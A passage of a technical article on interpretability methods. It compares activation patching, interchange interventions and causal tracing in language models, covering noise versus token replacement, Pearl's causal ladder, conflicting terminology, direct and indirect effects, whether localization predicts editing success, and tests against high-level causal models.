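| Name Movers | Copy the answer to the output | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Negative Name Movers | Push against the answer | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-Inhibition | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate Token | Register that a name has occurred before | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction | Register the same thing by another route | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method detected 6 of these 13 heads, but not the same 6. The sets also differed when Zhang and Nanda used the logit difference or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. So the choice of corruption changes which components one finds, although in this task both methods found genuine members of the circuit.

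Noise also produced one result that looks like an error. In that result, head 10 in layer 0 appeared to hurt the correct answer, but Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. On ordinary prompts, the head attends from the second mention of the name to the first, which signals that the name is repeated. Zhang and Nanda found that this attention pattern largely disappeared under noise.

Zhang and Nanda saw similar damage later in the model. On clean prompts, the Name Movers give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing a name preserves this behaviour but swaps the roles of the two names, whereas noise leaves the Name Movers split between them, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads, which largely determine what the Name Movers do, gave a recovery score of 1.04 with a replaced name but only 0.49 with noise. This last result is their most worrying.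 The restored activations were the right ones, but the behaviour only half returned, presumably because noise had reached the Name Movers by other routes. A low recovery score under noise may therefore mean that the rest of the run was too corrupted to use the restored state. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

In a second task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", for which any number above 45 is correct. Noise flagged most of the helpful heads that replacing the year flagged, although Zhang and Nanda describe the two sets as mostly disjoint. It flagged three of the five with the logit difference, and two of three and three of four with the other two measures. Noise also flagged up to five heads that replacement did not flag with the same measure. In a small model that completes Python documentation, noise again gave longer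 and messier lists for some measures, but two heads appeared in the lists for both methods and all three measures.

Noise doesn't always exaggerate how concentrated the effects of MLPs are. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, added or subtracted, these effects were up to four times more concentrated with replaced numbers than with noise. For multiplication the two methods nearly agreed, so a fixed correction for noise wouldn't work across tasks.

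The choice of which words to corrupt can matter more than the choice between noise and replacement. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on names but corrupted the first mention of each name and left the repetition alone. When they measured the logit difference, noise and replacement now both detected all three Name Movers and both Negative Name Movers, and neither detected any other heads, including the S-Inhibition heads. The earlier corruption changed which name is repeated, while this one changed the names themselves, so the two experiments traced different information.

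Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found a related sensitivity without using noise. They ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small twice, once by copying from clean to corrupted runs and once in the opposite direction. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919. When it contained three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell as low as 0.15. This doesn't replicate the comparison with noise, but it does show that two interchange interventions on the same pair of ordinary prompts can rank heads differently.

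These results support Zhang and Nanda's recommendation to replace tokens where possible and use noise when no suitable replacement exists. They do not justify discarding every finding obtained with noise, since some heads were still identified after each change of method.

### The same rung of Pearl's ladder

Some authors instead separate activation patching from interchange interventions by placing them on different rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which sorts causal questions by how much one must know to answer them. The first rung covers questions about association, such as whether patients who take a drug recover more often. The second covers questions about intervention, such as whether more patients would recover if doctors gave everyone the drug. The third covers counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would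 have recovered without it.

Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, part of the documentation for tools that test claims about circuits, puts activation patching and ablation on the second rung of Pearl's hierarchy. It puts interchange interventions on the third rung, along with causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent. The stated reason is that third-rung methods specify a complete counterfactual input and check whether the hypothesis predicts the outcome.

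To test this, write $Y(x, z)$ for the network's output on input $x$ with the internal variable $Z$ set to $z$, and $Z(x')$ for the value of $Z$ on input $x'$. Patching between two prompts and interchange interventions both produce

$$Y\big(x,\, Z(x')\big).$$

Statisticians know this expression well. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored by assay limit* (2026) calls it a "cross-world (or nested) counterfactual" because it joins two incompatible interventions: the patient receives the treatment, but the mediator takes the value it would have had without it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same expression for what patching computes, and treat causal tracing and interchange intervention as other names for that computation. Going by the form of the quantity, activation patching also belongs on the third rung, as does causal tracing with noise, where $x$ is the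 noised input and $x'$ is the clean one.

Other recent papers put patching on the second rung, which is also reasonable. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes a patch as an intervention that sets one activation to its value from the corrupted run. (It calls this an instance of Pearl's do-calculus, but that term refers to rules for deriving the effects of interventions from other data, which an experimenter who can intervene directly does not need.) Once the experimenter has recorded $Z(x')$, it is a fixed vector, and setting $Z$ to it is an ordinary intervention.

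Both descriptions can be correct because, in a deterministic network with known inputs, the third-rung quantity is the result of a second-rung experiment. The experimenter can run the same network on both $x$ and $x'$, and there are no unmeasured differences. In medicine, when a patient has taken the drug, nobody can observe what her mediator would have been without it. Other patients differ from her in ways that no one has measured, so statisticians need assumptions to estimate that value.

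The ladder still separates some questions about networks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places patching, causal tracing and ablation on the second rung, and reserves the third for asking whether the output would have changed "for this exact generation". The distinction matters when a model samples its next token. Two runs on the same prompt may then produce different texts, so answering the third-rung question requires reusing the random draws of the original run. The distinction also matters when a study reports only averages. A patch that raises the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, although it changed every run. But these differences can arise in any of the three procedures.

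Mechanistic Validity also puts activation patching on the second rung, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the method. It describes the component taking its clean value while the rest of the model runs on the corrupted input, which is $Y(x, Z(x'))$ again. It puts resample ablation on the second rung too, even though resample ablation copies a value from another input just as an interchange intervention does. Interchange interventions do differ in checking the result against a hypothesis, but writing down a prediction before the run doesn't change the quantity being measured. So if a test against a high-level model gives stronger evidence, the strength has to come from the prediction.

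## Who uses which name

The name a researcher uses may show where they learned the method, even if it doesn't specify the operation or the claim. Researchers were intervening on the internal states of networks before any of the three names existed. Geiger and colleagues date the first attempts to control a network's behaviour in this way to 2018, and the oldest study in Heimersheim and Nanda's list of activation patching variants is from 2019.

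### Where the names come from

Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced the name "interchange intervention" in their 2020 study of BERT and negation. Researchers who study causal abstraction still use it, and much of their work comes from Stanford University. *Causal Abstraction* lists eleven authors, seven of them with a Stanford affiliation. Researchers have also applied the theory of causal abstraction to weather patterns, brains, batteries and epidemics, which probably helps explain why Geiger and colleagues define the operation for any causal model, not just neural networks.

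Also in 2020, Vig and colleagues took the term "causal mediation analysis" from statistics. Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues kept the statistical terms "total effect" and "indirect effect" for what they measured but called their procedure for locating facts "causal tracing".

"Activation patching" is harder to date. According to Geiger and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used the term to mean interchange interventions in their 2022 study of GPT-2 small. That is the earliest use among the founding studies, though someone may well have used the phrase before. The term spread with research on circuits, helped by the two guides that Neel Nanda co-wrote in 2023 and 2024.

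The name "resampling ablation" came with causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues developed at Redwood Research. According to Geiger and colleagues, Chan and colleagues use it for swaps between two inputs that agree on the value of a high-level variable, which should leave the behaviour intact if the hypothesis is right. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for copying from a corrupted run into a clean one, which should damage the behaviour if the component is necessary. A finding that resample ablation had no effect therefore supports the hypothesis about the component in the first sense of the term, but in the second sense it suggests that the network can do without the component.

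Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe discuss the communities behind this vocabulary in *Mechanistic?* (2024). Geiger and colleagues summarize them as arguing that "mechanistic interpretability" often signals a cultural identity within the AI alignment community, not a single research programme. The term also has a narrow technical meaning, the causal analysis of a model's internal mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues cite Elhage, Wang, Nanda and their colleagues as examples of the cultural identity, and Vig, Meng and themselves as examples of the technical meaning. A preprint of Geiger and colleagues' paper, apparently an earlier version, cites researchers from both groups in one list, as members of one field.

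This division fits the history of the names fairly well. "Activation patching" spread in the first community, while "interchange intervention", "causal mediation analysis" and "causal tracing" came from the second. But Geiger and colleagues belong to one of the two communities they describe, and both communities run causal experiments on the internals of networks.

By 2026, a method's name is poor evidence of where the method came from. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses the name "activation patching" but credits the method to Meng and colleagues. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) writes "activation patching or causal mediation analysis" and cites Vig, Meng, Wang and Geiger together for it. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) likewise cites work from the mediation, abstraction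 and circuit traditions for a single procedure.

### Conflicting definitions

Several authors have tried to settle the usage, with different results:

| Source | Activation patching | Interchange intervention | Causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Nanda, 2023 | The technique | Another name for it | Another name for it |
| Geiger and colleagues, preprint | Synonym of "interchange intervention" | Setting variables to their values on other inputs | Ablation by adding noise |
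| Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024 | Any replacement of internal activations, including zero and mean ablation | Another name for it | Ambiguous, best avoided |
| Geiger and colleagues, journal version, 2025 | Any intervention on a network's hidden vectors | A specific type of intervention on causal models | Ablation by adding noise |
| *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026 | The technique | Another name for it | Another name for it |
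| Asiaee, 2026 | Evidence that a component supports a behaviour | Evidence that a simpler model behaves like the network | Same class as activation patching |

Geiger and colleagues proposed treating the two names as synonyms in the preprint of *Causal Abstraction*, but dropped the proposal from the version that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in May 2025. In the published version, they give the two names different meanings and warn that inconsistent terminology "can lead to confusion regarding the precise techniques being employed".

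Under the new definitions, neither term includes the other. Zero ablation is an activation patch but usually not an interchange intervention. Replacing a variable in a short algorithm with its value on another input is an interchange intervention but not an activation patch, because the algorithm has no hidden vectors. Copying an activation between two prompts in a network is both.

Neither version reserves "interchange intervention" for tests against a high-level model. Geiger and colleagues use interchange interventions to define the total, direct and indirect effects of mediation analysis, and they tend to call the comparison with a high-level model "causal abstraction analysis". Asiaee's division into two classes may be useful, but it doesn't match how the researchers who introduced the name use it.

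That line is also hard to draw by asking whether a study has a high-level model. A hidden vector completely mediates the input's effect on the output if the indirect effect through the vector equals the total effect. Geiger and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a high-level model with three variables, in which the input affects the output only through the vector. By this standard, a test for complete mediation already tests a high-level model, though one that doesn't specify what the vector represents. A name reserved for studies with a high-level model would need a rule for such minimal cases.

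Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the term "causal tracing" because some authors use it for the noise method of Meng and colleagues, and others for any copying from a clean run into a corrupted one. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) has the phrase in its title, but its patching fits neither sense. It pairs a safe input to a vision-language model with an unsafe one (for example, the same image with two prompts that differ in one word) and copies states in both directions. Noise can exaggerate how concentrated an effect is, so a reader who expects the noise method might discount the results for a reason that doesn't apply to swaps between two ordinary inputs.

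In that study, the experimenters also blend the two states. At a strength of 0.25, the new state is three quarters original and one quarter copied, and there may be no input that produces it. The patch is an ordinary interchange intervention only at full strength.

"Activation patching" has a similar problem with direction. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* defines it as copying from the corrupted run into the clean one, while *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* defines it as the reverse. The two definitions can give different results when a network has two heads, either of which is enough to produce the correct answer. Copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run restores the answer, but copying its corrupted output into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still works. The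 fairness paper takes an effect near zero to mean that the component is not on a causal path between the corrupted input and the difference in output, which would be wrong for these two heads.

The more technical vocabulary of mediation analysis doesn't remove the ambiguity. Let $x$ be the corrupted input, $x'$ the clean one, $Z$ the mediator, and $Y(x, Z(x'))$, as before, the output on $x$ with the mediator at its value on $x'$. The two versions of *Causal Abstraction* define the indirect effect differently:

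$$\text{preprint: } Y(x') - Y\big(x', Z(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{journal: } Y\big(x, Z(x')\big) - Y(x).$$

The preprint's definition measures what the network loses when only the mediator returns to its corrupted value, while the journal's measures what the network gains when only the mediator takes its clean value. With a correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, each head in the example has an indirect effect of 0 by the first definition and 1 by the second. Someone who compares "indirect effects" from two studies without checking the formulas could conclude that the studies disagree about a head when they measured different things.

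### Base, source, target and donor

The names of the two runs cause more practical trouble than the names of the methods, because mixing them up reverses the experiment. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an experiment on a vision transformer that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. The experimenters save an activation in the "base run", insert it into the "target run", and check whether the score for "vacuum cleaner" rises enough to change the prediction. Geiger and colleagues, however, use "base" for the input of the altered run. A reader who follows their convention would think the vacuum cleaner was the sound in the altered run, and would conclude that the patch had strengthened an answer the network was already giving.

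The overview calls this operation "interchange ablation". That name could also mislead, because "ablation" suggests removing information, while this experiment is meant to insert the information that makes the network answer "vacuum cleaner".

The labels "clean" and "corrupted" describe the inputs, not their roles in the swap, and sometimes they don't fit. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, study image classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as a watery background in a picture of a bird. They run the classifier on the original image and on a "reference" copy without the cue, then insert the reference run's internal states at the cue's location into the original run. If the behaviour being studied is reliance on the cue, the original image is the clean input in the technical sense, although most people would probably call the copy without the cue cleaner.

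The table translates the terms that different authors use:

| Source | Run that the experimenter alters | Run that supplies the value |
|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | base | source |
| Heimersheim and Nanda | destination | source |
| Lincroft and colleagues | target | source |
| *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* | recipient | donor |
| Khemais | receiver | donor |
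| Asiaee | source | donor |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* | target | base |
| *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* | clean | corrupted |
| *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* | corrupted | clean |
| Wang and Lu | original | reference |

"Base", "source", "clean" and "corrupted" each appear in both columns. "Target" appears in only one, but it is also used to describe an answer. Lincroft and colleagues' target prompt is about the Colosseum, and its ordinary answer is "Rome". In *Agentic Large Language Models*, the target answer is "Paris", which comes from the clean run on the Eiffel Tower. Raising the probability of "the target's answer" therefore means making "Rome" more likely in the first usage, which counts as a failure, and making "Paris" more likely in the second, which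 counts as a success.

In descriptions of attention, "source" and "destination" also refer to the positions a head moves information from and to, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that they use the words in an unrelated sense. "Donor" and "recipient" seem the safest pair, since neither is common in descriptions of transformers and it is obvious which one gives and which receives.

### One name or several

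The main argument for a single name is that findings about the operation apply whatever the researcher calls it. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of corrupted prompt changes which heads an experiment detects. This matters just as much to someone choosing source inputs to test whether a model implements an algorithm, but they might never find the result by searching for "interchange intervention".

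A shared name would also make it easier to recognize the same method in new work. Wang and Lu call their replacement "evidence withdrawal" and score it by "withdrawability". This score has the same form as the recovery score, though Wang and Lu, unlike Asiaee, keep values below 0 and above 1. A reader could easily take withdrawability for a new kind of measurement if Wang and Lu didn't state that their intervention belongs to the activation-patching family.

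A single name is useful only if it is specific enough. If a paper says only that a head was "patched", readers can't tell whether the new value came from another input, an average or no particular source. This is a good reason to reserve "interchange intervention" for values that come from another input, as Geiger and colleagues now do. For language models, "activation patching between two prompts" would be equally specific and easier for newcomers to understand.

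The case for using different names for different research claims is weaker. The distinction between locating a component and testing an algorithm is important, but the names don't reliably mark it. Some authors treat them as synonyms, others separate them by where the swapped-in value comes from, and Asiaee separates them by the kind of evidence. To tell whether a study tested a high-level model, a reader can check whether the researchers derived a counterfactual label from an explicit algorithm, rather than rely on their name for the swap.

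## What a patching effect shows

Many patching studies derive no counterfactual label. They report that replacing the activation of some component C changed the output, and by how much. This change shows that C had different values on the two inputs, because copying an identical value would have changed nothing. It also shows that the output depends on C's value, at least while the rest of the run stays as it was on the base input.

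A patching effect at component C doesn't show which difference between the prompts C carries. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" (answer "Germany") and "Joe Biden is the leader of" (answer "America"). The two leaders differ in name, native language and country, among other things, and C might carry any of these. The effect also doesn't show how the network uses C. C might raise the score of "Germany" directly, determine where a later head attends, or amplify a signal from another component.

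A large effect doesn't settle these questions either. Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A patch that removed any preference between the two answers would bring the corrupted run to 0, which gives a recovery score of 50%. A patch that supplied half of the missing information could get the same score.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

As before, let $x$ be the corrupted input, $x'$ the clean one, $Z$ the component and $Y$ the output. The total effect of changing the input is $Y(x') - Y(x)$. The direct effect is the change that remains when $Z$ keeps its old value, $Y(x', Z(x)) - Y(x)$. The two versions of *Causal Abstraction* define the indirect effect, the part that passes through $Z$, as a gain (the journal version) or as a loss (the preprint):

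$$\text{gain} = Y\big(x, Z(x')\big) - Y(x) \qquad\qquad \text{loss} = Y(x') - Y\big(x', Z(x)\big).$$

In a network that only adds up its components, the two are equal. They can differ when components interact, as in two small circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda use. Each circuit has two components, A and B, which are both 0 on $x$ and both 1 on $x'$. One circuit computes A AND B, and the other computes A OR B.

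If A is the mediator, setting A to 1 in the AND circuit while B is still 0 leaves the output at 0, so the gain is 0. Setting A back to 0 while B is 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the loss is 1. The OR circuit has a gain of 1 and a loss of 0, like the earlier pair of heads, either of which was enough on its own.

| Effect, with A as mediator | A AND B | A OR B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 |
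| Direct | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect, as a gain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect, as a loss | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The direct effect and the loss always add up to the total effect, because the term $Y(x', Z(x))$ cancels, but the direct effect and the gain may not. In the OR circuit, the direct effect and the gain add up to 2, twice the total effect. The recovery score of a denoising experiment, which is the gain divided by the total effect, is therefore not a component's share of the behaviour. A and B would each score 100% in the OR circuit and 0% in the AND circuit.

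Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use another convention, subtracting the output of the altered run from the output of the ordinary run on the same input. On a clean input, this gives the loss. On a corrupted input, it gives the gain with the opposite sign, so a component that restores the correct answer gets a negative indirect effect. They also allow the new value to be a mean or zero, in which case the "indirect effect" is the effect of an ablation.

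### Sufficiency, necessity and backup components

Denoising measures the gain and noising measures the loss, so Heimersheim and Nanda associate denoising with sufficiency and noising with necessity. Only noising detects A in the AND circuit, where A is necessary but not sufficient, and only denoising detects it in the OR circuit, where A is sufficient but not necessary. Both terms are relative to the rest of the run. For example, a component is sufficient if patching it restores the behaviour while everything that doesn't depend on the patch remains corrupted.

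A component may be sufficient even if it did little of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts consist of random words, noising shows that the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron are all necessary, while denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient. But the neuron's clean value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so restoring that value also restores the effect of the copying. A strong denoising effect therefore shows that the information has reached a component, but the network may have computed it well before that point. The same caution applies to causal tracing.

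Sufficiency is also a weak standard for a whole circuit, because some heads consistently reduce the logit difference in favour of the correct answer. If the helpful heads add 4 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 2, the full network has a logit difference of 2. A circuit that includes only half of the helpful contribution and no harmful heads would also reach 2, and would appear to explain the behaviour completely.

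Noising has the opposite problem, because it can miss redundant causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. If a cause has to be necessary, neither throw caused the bottle to break.

Language models have a version of this called backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails. When researchers ablate a Name Mover in GPT-2 small, another head takes over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups replace about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, noising a head that adds 3 to the logit difference would lower that difference by only 0.9. They think the remaining effect is usually large enough to notice.

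Mueller argues that ablating components one at a time would find the main head but miss the backup. It would find the main head only because the backup is incomplete. With a perfect backup, it would miss both heads, since removing the main one would change nothing and the backup does nothing while the main one works. Ablating the components already found and then retesting the others can help find backups, but testing every combination is infeasible. Mueller therefore recommends interventions in both directions, removing a component's activity where it is present and adding it where it is absent. He concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated a case like Suzy and Billy's in a large language model. The effects of components with similar functions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect.

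A component can also matter to an intermediate step while having little effect on the output. Earlier work on Pythia-70M, a small language model, had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a list, but the circuit included nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the output, and found a chain of features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Someone who had tested these features only by their effect on the output might have concluded that the model didn't need them.

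### One contrast and one set of prompts

A patching result also depends on the two inputs. Suppose the corrupted prompt in the Nobel example keeps "Nobel" and replaces only "Peace". The head then copies the same word in both runs, so patching it has no effect, although the model can't produce "Prize" without that head. A null result can thus mean that the component doesn't matter, that something else compensates for it, or that its activation is the same for both inputs. The last is easy to check by comparing the two activations.

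Rephrasing a prompt can change the result as well. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring how models store facts, applied causal tracing to the Eiffel Tower's location. The result pointed to layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". This example covers only one fact, and averaging over many prompts would presumably give a more stable result, but the average might not give the right layer for any one prompt.

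### Localization and editing

The choice of layer matters in practice because Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide which weights to edit. Their editing method, ROME, replaces a fact by changing one weight matrix in a single MLP. Its default for GPT-J is layer 6, chosen from tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing that fact gives the strongest effects.

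Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this expectation on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they used ROME to insert a false answer, editing one layer at a time at nine depths. They measured edit success by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. They measured the tracing effect at each layer by restoring the MLPs in a five-layer window and calculating how much of the correct answer's lost probability came back.

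The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was near zero at most layers and −0.13 at layer 6. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range researchers normally edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing within the usual range still worked.

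These figures may partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left more variance to explain, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most consistently, adding about 3 points, in a task designed to resemble causal tracing, where the edited model had to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject.

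Hase and colleagues think causal tracing addresses where the network's representations carry a fact during a run, which is a different question from where an edit would best change the fact that the model expresses. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

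This reply is convincing because the two interventions are different. Causal tracing inserts a value the network itself produced, while an editing method searches for any change that gives the desired answer. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so such a change may be possible at many depths. But if the two questions are separate, a successful edit can't confirm a localization either. Meng and colleagues edited an MLP to test their hypothesis about where GPT stores facts, so the edit's success now looks like much weaker support for that hypothesis.

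Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference from editing to localization on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They began with the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best allowed a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to these heads worked much better than adding one to 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special. But when they optimized the edit for each set of heads, the random heads were often just as effective, and the results were about as good as fine-tuning the whole model for truthfulness. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. The probed heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores. Because Wang and Veitch chose their heads by probing, the experiment does not test the accuracy of patching, but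 it does show that a successful edit is weak evidence for localization.

Later studies of editing give mixed results. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that ROME works almost as well without localization, but that the paper's own method, which edits individual neurons, does worse when the neurons are chosen at random. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Across layers, the rank correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in one of these models, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream, because editing Dream worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing identified. These correlations compare averages for each layer, so even the high one is compatible with the near-zero correlations that Hase and colleagues found for individual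 facts.

The type of localization also seems to matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that rank components by their effect on the output, including causal tracing, with a search for the MLPs that look up a fact. For one of their datasets, the researchers found these MLPs by path patching. They first identified the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLPs that affect it through those components. Fine-tuning only the lookup MLPs gave edits that held up better when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on some of the original facts. Fine-tuning the components found by output effects was often no better than updating the whole model. Since path patching is a patching method, this result is evidence against localizing by effect on the final output, but not against patching in general.

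*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning in models where the location of the information was known for certain. The models were trained on the personal details of invented people, and each group of profiles could change only its own 5% of the eligible weights. Even a simple unlearning method erased the details and withstood attempts to recover them when it targeted the right weights. Existing methods mostly missed those weights and were vulnerable to such attempts. Location can therefore matter a great deal for removing information, even if it hardly matters for inserting a new answer. The erasure experiments by Hase and colleagues measured success by how much the probability of the correct answer fell, and that probability can fall without the fact being removed from the weights. However, *LACUNA* didn't show that patching would have found the right weights. Patching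 finds activations, and ordinary training may not confine a fact to a fixed set of weights.

### The charge that patching only localizes

A common criticism of activation patching is that it only localizes: it can show that a component matters for a behaviour, but not what the component computes. This is correct for a single effect size, and may even overstate what the effect size shows. The effect shows that the component carries some difference between two inputs that affects the output, but not necessarily where the network computed or stored that information, or where one should edit it.

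The criticism is no longer accurate when researchers plan several contrasts in advance. Take the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The answer, "Mary", is the second of the two names. Suppose that patching a component C changes the logit difference, and that C might carry the answer's name, its position or both. Three source sentences distinguish these hypotheses:

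| Source sentence | What changes about the answer | C carries only the name | C carries only the position | C carries both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary gave | Name and position | Effect | Effect | Effect |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | Name | Effect | No effect | Effect |
| Mary and John … John gave | Position | No effect | Effect | Effect |

All three hypotheses predict an effect for the first source sentence, so only the experiments with the other two source sentences can distinguish between them. Wang and colleagues used contrasts of this kind to show that some heads in GPT-2 small pass on a position and hardly any information about the name.

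An unexpected effect is stronger evidence than a missing one. If patching from the second sentence changes the output, C must carry something besides the answer's position, because the position is the same in both runs. If the output doesn't change, C may still carry the name, because a backup component could be hiding the effect. Either way, the researchers can reject a hypothesis about what C represents without specifying an algorithm for the whole task. But these hypotheses predict only whether a patch will change the output, not which name the network will then give.

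## What a test against a high-level model adds

To predict which answer a patched network will give, researchers need a hypothesis about the whole computation from input to output. A high-level model is such a hypothesis, written as an explicit causal model, usually a short algorithm with named variables. Because its workings are fully known, researchers can calculate the result of an intervention on it before patching the network.

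### Three networks that add

This invented example extends the earlier one of a network that adds three digits. Three networks each output the correct sum of $x$, $y$ and $z$, and each contains a unit $h$. In the partial-sum network, $h$ holds $x + y$, and a later step adds $z$. In the copying network, $h$ holds only $x$, and a later step adds the other two digits. In the total network, $h$ holds $x + y + z$, and later steps pass it on. A researcher who can't tell the networks apart tests the hypothesis that $h$ holds $x + y$.

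Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and the source input is (4, 2, 3), which sums to 9. Copying $h$ from the source run into the base run changes the output to 9 in all three networks, so each has a recovery score of 1. The hypothesis also predicts 9, so all three pass the test against the high-level model. Neither measure can distinguish the networks with this pair, because the inputs differ only in $x$ and $h$ carries that difference in every network.

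With (4, 5, 6) as the source, the hypothesis predicts 12, as in the original example, and the results differ:

| Network | Value copied into $h$ | Output | Recovery score | Output matches the predicted 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-sum | 9 | 12 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Copying | 4 | 9 | 0.33 | No |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 1 | No |

The total network has the highest recovery score, even though the hypothesis is false for that network. The recovery score is higher the closer a patch moves the output to the source's answer, 15. Lincroft and colleagues give the usual interpretation, that a shift towards the source's behaviour shows the activation was sufficient to produce it. But the high-level model predicts 12, which is not the answer to either input. If the networks were language models, a researcher who measured only the logit difference between "15" and "6" might not notice that "12" had become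 the top answer.

However, a researcher could have picked out the partial-sum network from the recovery scores alone if they had expected a score of exactly 0.67, which corresponds to an output of 12. The high-level model provides that expected value, without which the researcher would see 0.67 only as a weaker result than 1.

A single correct prediction is weak evidence, but testing all one million input pairs distinguishes the networks. The partial-sum network gives the predicted output for every pair. The copying network does so only when both inputs have the same $y$, and the total network only when both have the same $z$. Each of these conditions holds for 10% of pairs.

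### The correspondence between algorithm and network

An algorithm yields no predictions about a network until an alignment links each of the algorithm's variables to a group of neurons, and the variable's values to states of that group. Geiger and colleagues allow some neurons to belong to no variable, and the high-level model does not represent those neurons.

An aligned intervention makes matching changes in both systems, and the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if they agree after every such intervention. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the state of the network after intervention $i$, $\tau$ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions, the condition is

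$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)},$$

where $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the algorithm after the matching intervention.

A researcher can sometimes rule out an alignment without intervening on anything. In the copying network, $h$ is 1 for both (1, 2, 3) and (1, 5, 3), but $x + y$ is 3 for the first and 6 for the second, so no translation of $h$ into $x + y$ exists. The total network fails in the same way, because $h$ is 6 for both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1), but $x + y$ is 3 for the first and 5 for the second. Geiger and colleagues note that abstraction doesn't hold in such cases. This check is of little use in a real language model, where a site is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and two inputs will rarely produce exactly the same vector.

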